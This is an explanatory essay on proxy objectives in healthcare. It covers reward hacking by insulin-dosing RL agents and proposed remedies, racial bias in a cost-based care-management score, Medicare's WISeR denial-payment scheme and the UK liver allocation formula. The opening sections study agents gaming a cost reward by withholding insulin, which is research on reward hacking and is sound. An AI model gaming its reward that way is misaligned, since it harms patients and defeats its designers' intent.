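Much of *Correlated Proxies* is about how to define reward hacking. Under an earlier definition, a proxy was unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, and hardly any real proxies meet that condition. But a definition that covered every reward with bad results would include rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign flipped.

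Laidlaw and colleagues get around this by comparing everything with a *base policy*, some ordinary way of doing the task. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. An agent that optimises the proxy is hacking it if

*J*(agent) < *J*(base policy),

where *J* is the expected true reward. In other words, the designer would have done better to leave the ordinary policy in place.

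For the glucose task, the base policy is a network that imitates a standard feedback controller. Cost and health risk rise together under this policy, probably because an ordinary controller gives large doses when blood sugar is high, so the expensive moments are also the risky ones. This relationship doesn't hold for an agent that withholds insulin, because its patient is cheap to treat but very ill. The agent that optimised cost alone scored −599,000 against −72,600 and was clearly reward hacking.

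Under this definition, it is unclear whether the larger networks in the 2022 study were hacking the health reward, because Pan and colleagues compared them with smaller networks rather than with an ordinary controller. Treatment under a large network could cost more than under a small one but still less than standard care. The choice of base policy also matters, since a poor one is easy to outperform.

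### Staying close to an ordinary controller

The definition also suggests a remedy. If the proxy is reliable only in familiar situations, an agent should be free to improve on it but pay a penalty for leaving those situations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*)],

with both gains measured against the base policy, in standard deviations. *D* is the chi-squared divergence. To calculate it, one takes each combination of situation and dose that the agent produces, works out how many times more often the agent produces it than the base policy does, averages these ratios over the agent's behaviour, and subtracts one.

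Suppose the correlation is 0.8. If *D* is 0.25 and the agent improves the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If *D* is 100, the agent would have to improve the proxy by more than 6 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any rise in the true reward. *D* becomes very large if the agent holds blood sugar at a level that the ordinary controller almost never reaches. The researchers therefore trained agents on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √*D*.

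They also tried the kind of penalty developers commonly use when training language models, which compares only the actions. In the glucose task, it compares the doses but not the blood-sugar levels that result.

| What the agent optimised | Health score in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Cost alone | −599.0 |
| Cost, with a common penalty for unusual doses | −73.4 |
| Nothing (the base policy) | −72.6 |
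| Cost, with the √*D* penalty for unusual situations and doses | −47.6 |
| Health itself | −43.4 |

When an agent was rewarded for saving money, penalising unusual doses prevented disaster but did no better than the base policy, an ordinary insulin controller. An agent can give slightly less insulin than the controller at every reading, so each dose looks harmless while blood sugar drifts far out of the healthy range over time. Penalising unusual situations as well made the agent treat the patient better than the controller did, closing 86% of the gap between the controller and an agent that optimised health directly.

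That result is impressive, but the researchers tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one that scored best on the health reward, which a designer might not have. The theory does recommend a strength, but it depends on *r*, which can't be calculated without measuring health for at least the base policy.

### Repairing a reward after seeing its effects

The penalty also needs a reasonably good controller for the agent to stay close to. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) looked for a method that works without one. They first train an agent on the flawed reward, here the cost reward. They then pair stretches of the agent's behaviour, each nearly a week long, with stretches from a weak reference controller, and a judge picks the better stretch in each pair. A second network learns a correction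 to add to the cost reward so that the corrected reward agrees with the judge's choices. They then train a new agent on the corrected reward and repeat the process.

Many different corrections would fit the same set of judgments. The method favours those that leave the cost reward unchanged for pairs it already ranks correctly. When the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse week over raising it for the better one. Raising it might lead the new agent to copy the reference controller, which is usually better than an agent that optimises cost but may still be mediocre.

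After two rounds of correction, the new agents had better health scores in the glucose task than the reference controller and agents from every competing method, including the one that penalises unusual behaviour. Replacing the reference controller with an untrained network made little difference, so the method seems to depend more on having a controller to compare against than on how good that controller is.

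But the repaired reward was still a proxy. When the researchers trained agents on it for much longer than they had during the repair, the patient's health eventually got worse. They advise training only for as long as the repair did. This is workable, but it means the reward can be trusted only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

The researchers simulated the judge's choices from the health reward, with some random error, because asking experts would have cost too much. Each round in the glucose task used 1,521 comparisons, which would take a doctor about 25 hours even at one minute each. The method moves the reward towards whatever the judge prefers, so with an accountant as the judge, it could in principle turn a health reward into a cost reward.

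### Writing the reward from a description

The September 2026 paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues presents a method meant to get the reward right before any agent gives a dose. The method starts from a written description of what somebody wants. Two copies of Google's Gemini 3 model, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, discuss the task and settle on a short list of things the program can measure. They also write code to measure each one and guess its likely range.

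The method then generates pairs of outcomes within those ranges that differ in at most two respects. For instance, one outcome might involve more insulin but fewer low readings than the other. A language model reads the description and picks the outcome that fits it better. The method uses many such choices to work out how much weight each measurement should get.

To test the new reward, the researchers ranked 500 simulated runs by it and by the true reward, then scored how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, they had the language model write a reward directly from the same description.

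| Goal | Description | Model writes the reward directly | Model chooses between outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Realistic | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Health | Very detailed | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Cost | Realistic | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Cost | Very detailed | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Choosing between outcomes worked better in every row, and the difference was largest for health. More detail did not help the model write a health reward directly, perhaps because balancing the terms is harder than knowing what they are. The averages come from only three repetitions, and some are very uncertain. For example, the 0.27 has a standard error of 0.29.

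A high score also doesn't show that the reward is safe to optimise. The researchers did not train dosing agents on the new rewards because that would have taken too much computing. The 500 runs came from agents at various stages of learning the true reward, so they may include few of the strange strategies that a slightly different reward would encourage. The cost reward also correlated with good health under an ordinary controller, but that correlation failed when an agent optimised the reward.

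Patients and doctors can read a description, which is an advantage over a formula. A language model wrote the realistic description of the cost goal from a summary of the formula. Under that description, higher blood sugar is acceptable when lowering it would cost more than it saves in hospital fees. It ends with the instruction to "Spend the least amount of money possible while keeping the patient alive." Few patients would agree to that, although the formula amounts to much the same thing. The method itself does not protect patients from such a goal, since it reproduced the cost goal at least as accurately as the health goal.

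### One patient and no shared budget

All of these experiments simulate one patient at a time, who receives every dose the program orders, so insulin for one patient never reduces the supply for another. If a clinic's patients shared a fixed insulin budget, a program that minimised total risk could leave some of them short, as in the two-district example, but none of the four papers tests this.

They don't measure inequality either. Suppose a larger network prescribed 10 extra units a day to two patients with incomes of $100,000 and $20,000. At $0.32 a unit, the extra insulin would cost each of them about $1,170 a year, roughly 1% of the first income and 6% of the second. Neither reward includes income, so the doses would be the same. If the poorer patient skipped some doses to save money, her blood sugar would rise, and the plan with the lower simulated risk might be safer only for the patient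 who could afford it.

The 2022 result about poorer patients is based on average prices, not what those patients pay, and insurance can shift either bill to somebody else. The researchers also didn't ask people with diabetes how they would weigh safety against cost from week to week. The 2025 and 2026 papers used formulas and language models to make all of those choices.

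## Healthcare spending as the target in US care management and Medicare review

In the insulin simulations, researchers could switch the reward from health to cost without consequences for any real patient. American health systems have long used predicted spending to decide which patients get extra help, giving more care to those likely to cost a lot. Since January 2026, the federal government has also paid technology companies a share of what Medicare saves when the companies turn down requests for certain treatments.

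### A score for choosing patients

Care management programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a team of dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to select the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, gained rare outside access to a commercial product's inputs, scores and objective, along with the medical records of the patients it scored. By industry estimates, American organisations apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

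The product used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. Its target variable was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The health system in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who decided whether the programme would help.

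The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For each year, they checked the scores against patients' later healthcare costs and how ill they turned out to be.

### Equal spending and unequal illness

The score predicted its target, healthcare spending, well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients averaged $35,541 and White patients $34,059. A check of only whether the score predicted spending equally well for both groups would have shown little disparity.

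Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in long-term blood sugar implies a 30% difference in mortality, although that figure is extrapolated from other research, not based on deaths among these patients.

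Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active conditions but cost only 12% more.

A made-up example shows why better prediction wouldn't have helped. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $8,000 of spending a year in one group and $6,000 in another, and a model predicts every patient's spending perfectly. If the programme takes everyone expected to cost at least $24,000, people in the first group qualify with three conditions, while people in the second need four. A patient in the second group with three conditions is predicted to cost $18,000 and gets no help. Leaving group membership out of the inputs doesn't change this, because the model can learn the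 difference from past bills.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned to a Black doctor. Black patients in the hospital's data also had fewer planned operations and specialist visits for their level of illness, and more spending on emergency care and dialysis, which is roughly what one would expect if they received care late.

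The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since it leaves out illnesses no doctor has recorded. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits despite being sicker, so the count may understate how much sicker they were.

### From 17.7% to 46.5%

Black patients made up 17.7% of those whom the score automatically identified for the programme. To estimate their share without the gap in illness, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

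This figure, the study's best-known, is a good measure of how badly the score ranked Black patients relative to White ones. It is not a forecast of what a better score would do, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance. The swaps also brought in only Black patients, although there must have been some very ill White patients below the cut-off. The study's experiments with other target variables give a better idea of what a hospital could achieve in practice.

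They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the target, and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total cost and another predicted "avoidable" cost, meaning spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions active that year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
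|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing only the model's target, from total cost to chronic conditions, nearly doubled the Black share to 26.7%, though this is still well below 46.5%.

### If the programme is meant to save money

A hospital executive might argue that cost was the right target, because care management is partly meant to reduce spending and it seems sensible to look for savings among the most expensive patients. The vendor was not unusual in taking this view. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

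But total cost is a poor target even if the only goal is to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes save money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The relevant column in the table is therefore avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable cost selected patients who accounted for 21.5% of it, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost. It also selected about 50% more Black patients. Even the model trained on illness did about as well as the total-cost model, at 18.2%. For a hospital, switching to the illness model would mostly have meant leaving out patients with large bills that a nurse probably couldn't have reduced.

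Total cost failed as a proxy whether the programme was meant to help people with complex health needs or to save money. It understated the needs of Black patients, and it directed programme places towards spending that the programme was less likely to prevent.

### Need is still not benefit

The other objection is harder to answer, because health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and neither the commercial score nor any of the three experimental models tested that assumption. Sheth and colleagues describe a comatose patient whom a care coordinator could hardly help, but who would probably rank near the top on chronic conditions as well as on cost. Replacing cost with illness corrects the comparison between equally ill Black and White patients, but it might also give places to people the programme can't help.

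The patients the score missed might have benefited from the programme. Many had poorly controlled diabetes or high blood pressure, and a nurse who checks on medication and arranges appointments can help with both. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the programme, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

Ranking patients by predicted benefit, as the clinics in Sheth and colleagues' study did, is an attractive alternative, but it can still treat a lack of care as a lack of need, as the cost score does. If developers measure benefit by hospital visits avoided, the model will predict a small benefit for someone who is ill but rarely goes to hospital, because that person has few visits to avoid.

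### What the doctors and the vendor did

The score didn't make the final decision for most patients. Doctors saw information from the records of everyone above the 55th percentile and could recommend people whom the score had underrated. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.83). The enrolled patients weren't noticeably sicker than a random selection either. They accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for the random selection.

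Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level would have raised the Black share to 26.9% and nearly doubled the share of illness covered. The doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that the data don't record, such as a patient not wanting to take part, and administrative rules also limited who could enrol. Still, showing doctors more information did little to correct the score.

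After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the vendor. The vendor repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured people, and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The replication matters because the original results came from a single hospital.

The vendor and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The change required no new statistical method and no data on race in the model. The vendor could therefore fix most of the problem with a small change, but the 84% comes from a test on its data and doesn't show that any patient had yet received help as a result. When the paper appeared, Obermeyer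 and colleagues were still working with the company, unpaid, to get a better version into a future release.

### Medicare pays for spending that doesn't happen

The vendor of a care management score can change the target without losing income, as long as hospitals still want to buy the product. A company paid from the savings it produces would lose income by changing the target. A new programme pays companies this way in Medicare, the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities.

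The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calls the programme the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, it began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The companies started taking requests on January 5 for treatments from January 15 onwards. The programme is due to run until the end of 2031. It applies to Original Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, not to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide coverage.

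In each state, one company uses AI and other software to review requests for certain treatments, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators, and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. CMS chose treatments that may do little for some patients and have a history of waste or fraud. It excluded emergency care and care that would be dangerous to delay.

A doctor can ask for approval in advance, which is called prior authorization. In the alternative described in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor treats the patient without asking first, and the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. In both cases, the company is supposed to apply Medicare's existing coverage rules.

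There is a reasonable case for checking whether treatments are necessary. Original Medicare pays for each service, so doctors and manufacturers can earn more by providing treatments that patients don't need. Unnecessary operations can also injure patients. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that CMS told applicants waste may account for about a quarter of American health spending.

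CMS pays the reviewers in an unusual way. The contractors that ordinarily process Medicare claims are paid based on the cost of their reviews, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), a copy of Senate proceedings. A WISeR company receives a share of "averted expenditures", which CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* says come from requests that didn't lead to a paid claim.

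CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains how CMS calculates what a company earns for a denial. The company earns nothing for an approval. When the company denies a request before treatment, CMS starts with the average amount Medicare spends on that treatment in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the company's work. When the company rejects a claim for treatment already given, CMS starts with the amount it would have paid for the claim.

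Averted spending is therefore a proxy for waste, and the two are equal only if every refused treatment was wasteful. If a company refuses a necessary operation and the patient gives up, Medicare saves as much as it would have on a useless operation at the same price, and the company earns the same fee.

### How much the safeguards protect patients

CMS anticipated this problem and included several safeguards. A licensed clinician has to review every denial, so software can't refuse a treatment alone. CMS audits decisions for accuracy and speed, reduces payments to companies that do poorly and can remove them from the programme. A company can earn only one payment per patient for each type of treatment, and it loses that payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the company pays for each new review.

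These rules make careless denials less profitable, but how much less depends partly on the size of the quality adjustment. A low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%, according to WISeR records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

Suppose a company earns $100 for each denial that stands. It receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 fail Medicare's criteria. If it denies only those, it earns $10,000. If it also denies 100 requests that it should have approved, and doctors get 40 of those decisions reversed, then 160 denials stand. Even with a 10% penalty on every payment, the company earns $14,400. It would earn more than $10,000 even if only 12 wrongful denials stood, since 112 × $90 is $10,080. This calculation leaves out the cost of reviewing resubmissions and the risk of losing the contract, and either could outweigh the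 gain. But the percentage penalty is too small to deter wrongful denials on its own.

Patients also can't appeal a refusal made before treatment. CMS says that patients and doctors keep their right to appeal a denied claim, but there is no claim until the patient has been treated. A patient who is refused in advance can ask the doctor to resubmit the request or to go ahead without approval. Before going ahead, the doctor has to warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. Patients who could cover the bill may accept that risk and appeal later, but those who couldn't are more likely to go without treatment, and then there is no claim to appeal and the company keeps its fee.

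The clinician's review may be the most important protection, but the care management study is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. Doctors in that study had the patients' records and still enrolled a group that resembled a random selection of people with similar scores. A WISeR reviewer may do better, because comparing one request with written criteria is a more definite task. However, the reviewer works for a company that earns money only when requests are denied.

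The companies' software could be designed to apply Medicare's rules accurately, even though the companies profit from denials. Outsiders can't tell what its objective is because, as EFF notes, little is known about how the models work or what data the companies used to train them. Researchers could see the problem with the care management score because they could read its objective, whereas only the payment rule is public for WISeR.

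### Denials and delays in 2026

The most widely quoted figures on denials come from Texas. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved initially, rising to 84% after a physician's review. More than half of the requests not approved at first were therefore approved later.

What these figures mean depends on when that review took place. If it was the check that CMS requires before any denial, the clinicians were catching many of the software's mistakes, and patients may barely have noticed. If it followed a resubmission, many patients first received a wrongful refusal.

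The final rate of 16% left unapproved in Texas isn't extraordinary. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025. One would expect a higher rate in WISeR because CMS deliberately chose treatments that it suspected doctors of overusing.

Other states may look worse. According to EFF, two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and Virtix, the company for Washington State, denied more than it approved. A rate that high needs explaining, but it doesn't prove that the fees caused the denials. All six companies work under the same payment rules. Yet Innovaccer, in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, which a company interested only in its fees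 would be unlikely to propose.

The evidence of delays is stronger. Companies are supposed to answer within three days, but the records EFF obtained include a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Hanson describes letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March.

| Company and state | Problem that CMS raised | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
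| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and said it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denials | No written reply among the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still closed after a month's extension | No written reply among the released records |

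These letters cover a rushed first three months, and the companies may have improved since. But in April, 16 hospitals in Washington State told their trade association that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Sen. Cantwell's office published the survey in its *Snapshot Report*, which is openly hostile to the programme, and hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses to pay, but CMS's own letters describe similar backlogs. The delays look more like poor preparation than a way of making money, because the company earns nothing from an unanswered request. According to doctors' complaints in the EFF records, some patients were crying in pain while they waited for spinal procedures.

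Information on appeals is even scarcer. In a June letter, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for each state's appeal rate, the number of denials and the distribution of waiting times. In Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, lawmakers complain that CMS hasn't released comprehensive data. Without an appeal rate, we can't tell how often companies lose a fee for a wrongful denial, which is the main question about the payment rule.

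The programme is still fairly small. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* expects a modest effect in the first year, because relatively few people use these treatments. Most of the spending is on skin substitutes and has grown mainly because of rising prices, which prior authorization can't change. But CMS could extend the programme. A June 2025 planning document, also among the EFF records, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and some medications as possible additions. A wrongful refusal or a month's delay could do far more harm for these than for treatment of an arthritic knee.

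In July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR, Hanson reports. A House committee approved a ban on funding the programme, but the ban never became law. WISeR was still operating in November.

### Which patients bear the denials

Nobody has shown which patients face the denials and delays. Neither CMS's descriptions of the programme nor EFF's account of the records breaks down denials and delays by race, income or severity of illness, and the letters Hanson describes don't show what happened to individual patients. The companies may mostly refuse useless treatments, and the burden may fall evenly across patients, but these sources don't establish either.

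The care management study suggests one way the burden could be uneven. A WISeR request may need recent visit notes, scans and a history of earlier treatments. Patients who have seen fewer specialists are likely to have fewer of these records, so a reviewer might turn them down for lack of evidence even if they are just as ill. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients had fewer specialist visits than white patients who were equally ill. If the same were true in the six WISeR states, reviewers who applied the rules consistently could still deny Black patients more often.

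An exemption for reliable doctors might add to the difference. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) describes a plan to exempt doctors and suppliers from review if they have made at least 10 requests and had 90% of them approved. The plan is due to begin in Washington State in July. A practice that makes only four requests in the assessment period can't qualify, even if all are approved, so its patients would still face reviews that patients of a busier practice could avoid.

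CMS could compare how often people with the same condition are refused in richer and poorer neighbourhoods without collecting anything new from doctors. Every request already includes the patient's Medicare number, date of birth, address and diagnosis.

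## The UK liver score and its five-year limit

Healthcare spending can be a poor proxy for health. Since March 2018, the UK has used a more direct measure, predicted survival, to allocate donated livers. When a liver becomes available, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score estimates how much longer each patient on the waiting list would live with that liver than without it, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. No company earns a fee from the score. However, it gave many younger patients low priority, and in its first few years it rarely selected anyone with liver cancer.

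### Days of life within five years

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose the patient who seemed to need one most. The new scheme ranks patients nationally. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs it, says on its *National Liver Offering Scheme* page that the aims are to gain more years of life from the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. It counted 781 people on the list in its 2024/25 report.

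For each patient and each liver, the formula is

score = M2 − M1.

M2 is the number of days the patient can expect to be alive during the five years after receiving that liver. M1 is the number of days the patient can expect to be alive during the next five years without a transplant. If *S*(*t*) is the predicted chance of being alive after *t* days, each of them equals

∫ *S*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1,826,

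which is the area under a survival curve that stops at five years. The highest possible value is therefore 1,826 days. A patient who would live another forty years with the transplant gets no more credit than one who would live exactly five.

The models use 28 facts about the donor and the patient, according to *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues. A 2021 methods paper for NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* reports that statisticians originally estimated M1 from 4,827 people who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012, and M2 from 3,484 transplants in the same years.

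The score's developers chose five years because five years of follow-up were readily available and longer follow-up was not, according to an explanation quoted by Narayanan and colleagues. The dates support this, since the statisticians extracted the records in mid-2014, when a patient who had received a liver at the end of 2012 had only about eighteen months of follow-up. Data on survival without a transplant were even scarcer. Few patients are still waiting after two years, so most of a five-year prediction for the waiting list covers a period with hardly any patients.

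The score allocates only some livers. Patients in the "super-urgent" category come first, and livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to individual centres, where doctors choose the recipient. A random draw sends about a tenth of the livers that reach the ordinary national list to a separate group of patients whose illness the usual severity scale doesn't capture, such as people with unbearable itching. Offers to patients ranked by the score led to a little over a third of transplants between March 2018 and September 2025 (2,389 of 6,623), based on figures in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

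### Why older patients score higher

In 2024, researchers published a test of the score on 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. All had complete records and liver disease severe enough for the UK waiting list. The researchers used representative synthetic data for other details the formula requires. The table gives the median predictions in days.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
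|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant (M2) | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Survival without a transplant (M1) | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Older patients' scores were nearly twice as high as younger patients', although blood tests suggested that the two groups were equally ill. The median on UKELD, the British scale of liver disease severity, was 56 in both. Some older patients could expect an offer even with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed one above 60.

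M1, the waiting-list prediction, accounts for about 96% of the older group's advantage. The older group's predicted survival is 598 days shorter than the younger group's without a transplant and 26 days longer with one.

The five-year limit explains why M2 matters so little. Narayanan and colleagues note that about 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so M2 is around four and a half years for most groups. If M2 were 1,600 days for everyone, the score would be 1,600 − M1 and would rank patients by how soon they were likely to die without a transplant. The score therefore mostly measures urgency, though it was meant to measure benefit. This is odd, because the main argument for replacing the old system was that the new one would take survival after the transplant into account.

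Older patients may well die sooner than younger ones with similar blood tests, and if so, a measure of urgency should favour them. But there are reasons to doubt that the gap is as wide as 263 days to 861. Before 2018, doctors gave livers to the patients who needed them most, and those patients then dropped out of the waiting-list data. If doctors moved quickly when a young patient deteriorated, the records would contain few deaths among the young, and waiting would look safer for them than it was. The statisticians knew about this general problem and gave extra weight to patients who resembled those who had left the list for a transplant. However, they left out those weights when they later tested which factors to keep in an updated version of the score.

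### Removing the limit

Suppose one liver suits both a 65-year-old and a 30-year-old. In the table below, the five-year figures are the Edinburgh medians converted to years, and the rest are invented.

| Period counted | Gain for the 65-year-old | Gain for the 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 4.4 − 0.7 = 3.7 | 4.3 − 2.4 = 1.9 |
| Ten years | 7.6 − 0.9 = 6.7 | 8.2 − 3.2 = 5.0 |
| Whole life | 12 − 1 = 11 | 30 − 4 = 26 |

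With a five-year limit, the older patient ranks well ahead, but the younger one gains more than twice as much over a whole lifetime. In these figures, a ten-year limit narrows the gap, but the older patient still ranks first. A modest extension might therefore do little for younger patients, even if it were easier to justify with the available data.

Longer follow-up would also improve only M2. Some people who received livers in 2006 have now lived with them for twenty years, so M2 could cover a much longer period than it did in 2018. M1 can't improve in the same way because patients will always leave the waiting list when they get a transplant or die.

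Urgency is a better argument than the five-year score for putting the older patient first, because treating the more urgent patient can save more years of life in total. The last row compares a transplant today with no transplant ever, but a 30-year-old who can safely wait may get the next liver. Suppose the 65-year-old will die before another suitable liver arrives, while the 30-year-old has an 80% chance of surviving to receive one. Giving today's liver to the younger patient then removes a 20% risk of losing 30 years, which saves about 6 years on average. Giving it to the older patient saves 11.

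The argument depends on the next liver going to the younger patient. If the chance of that falls below about 63%, the younger patient should get today's liver instead. A young patient whose score stays low can be passed over for a new older patient every time a liver becomes available, so the chance of getting the next one may be much lower than it looks from the number of livers available.

Whether the five-year limit makes the score a bad proxy depends on which of the scheme's two aims it is meant to serve. If the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible, the score is clearly misspecified because it ignores everything after five years. A measure of urgency is close to what the scheme needs if the aim is to prevent deaths on the waiting list, and the remaining objection is about who has to wait, which better data can't settle. A lifetime score would also disadvantage some patients,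 since it could leave a 65-year-old to die in order to give a 30-year-old a liver a few months earlier.

### A separate formula for cancer patients

M1 also caused a different problem for liver cancer patients. The statisticians fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues describe a strange result that other researchers had reported. If a patient's record changed from "no cancer" to "cancer" and everything else stayed the same, the predicted survival without a transplant went up. The score is M2 minus M1, so each extra day of predicted survival without a transplant lowers it by a day. A patient with an M2 of 1,500 days and an M1 of 400 scores 1,100, but if the cancer model puts M1 at 900, the score falls to 600.

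The two models drew on very different groups of patients. In the original data, the median level of bilirubin, a pigment that builds up as the liver fails, was 57 in patients without cancer and 21 in those with it. Many cancer patients have livers that still work fairly well, and the danger comes from the tumour. Only 660 cancer patients had complete records, compared with 3,859 patients without cancer. The problem appears only when both models score the same patient, so anyone who read either model alone could easily have missed it.

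The predictions also depended on which year the statisticians chose as the baseline for new patients. They had to choose one because survival differed by the year in which patients had joined the list. They used 2009 for cancer and 2006 for other diseases, and later found that the baseline survival curve varied greatly with the year chosen.

A working group ran 14 simulations of alternatives, using data from real patients in the scheme's first full financial year. It decided to use newer records, which included 1,387 cancer patients. It also agreed to use an estimated baseline curve for survival on the waiting list, based partly on other registries, because there were so few UK data beyond two years. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the formula for patients without cancer, although that factor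 had been statistically significant.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and colleagues' article points to a published defence of the low cancer scores. Younger people with cancer often have stable livers, and those who have an early transplant can do badly because the cancer returns. That could justify some delay, but a model that treats a tumour as a sign of longer survival is still hard to defend. It is also unclear how well the update worked. In April 2025, seven patient groups were still asking whether it had achieved its intended effect, in a joint response published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025).

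### Did the scheme save lives?

The best case for the scheme comes from its own evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues. It found that waiting-list deaths fell significantly in the first two years (p < 0.0001). Patients also survived longer after joining the list (p = 0.005), and survival after a transplant didn't get worse.

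The Edinburgh researchers, who criticise the score's treatment of younger patients, acknowledge another benefit. As livers moved from younger to older patients, death rates evened out across the age range. Someone who thinks everybody on the list should have the same chance of surviving the wait could reasonably call this a success and say that the old system was the one with an age bias.

The longer record is less impressive. The Ninety Month Review counts patients who died on the waiting list or left it because they became too ill.

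| Died or became too ill | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year of joining the list | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Within two years of joining the list | 12–14% | 9–14% |

The figures are ranges across yearly groups of patients. In at least one year since 2018, the one-year figure was higher than in any of the earlier years shown. The formula may not be the cause, because more people will die waiting when livers are harder to get, whatever rule decides who receives them. The share of patients who got a transplant within a year also varied, from 59% to 74%, and was 61% for those who joined the list in 2023/24.

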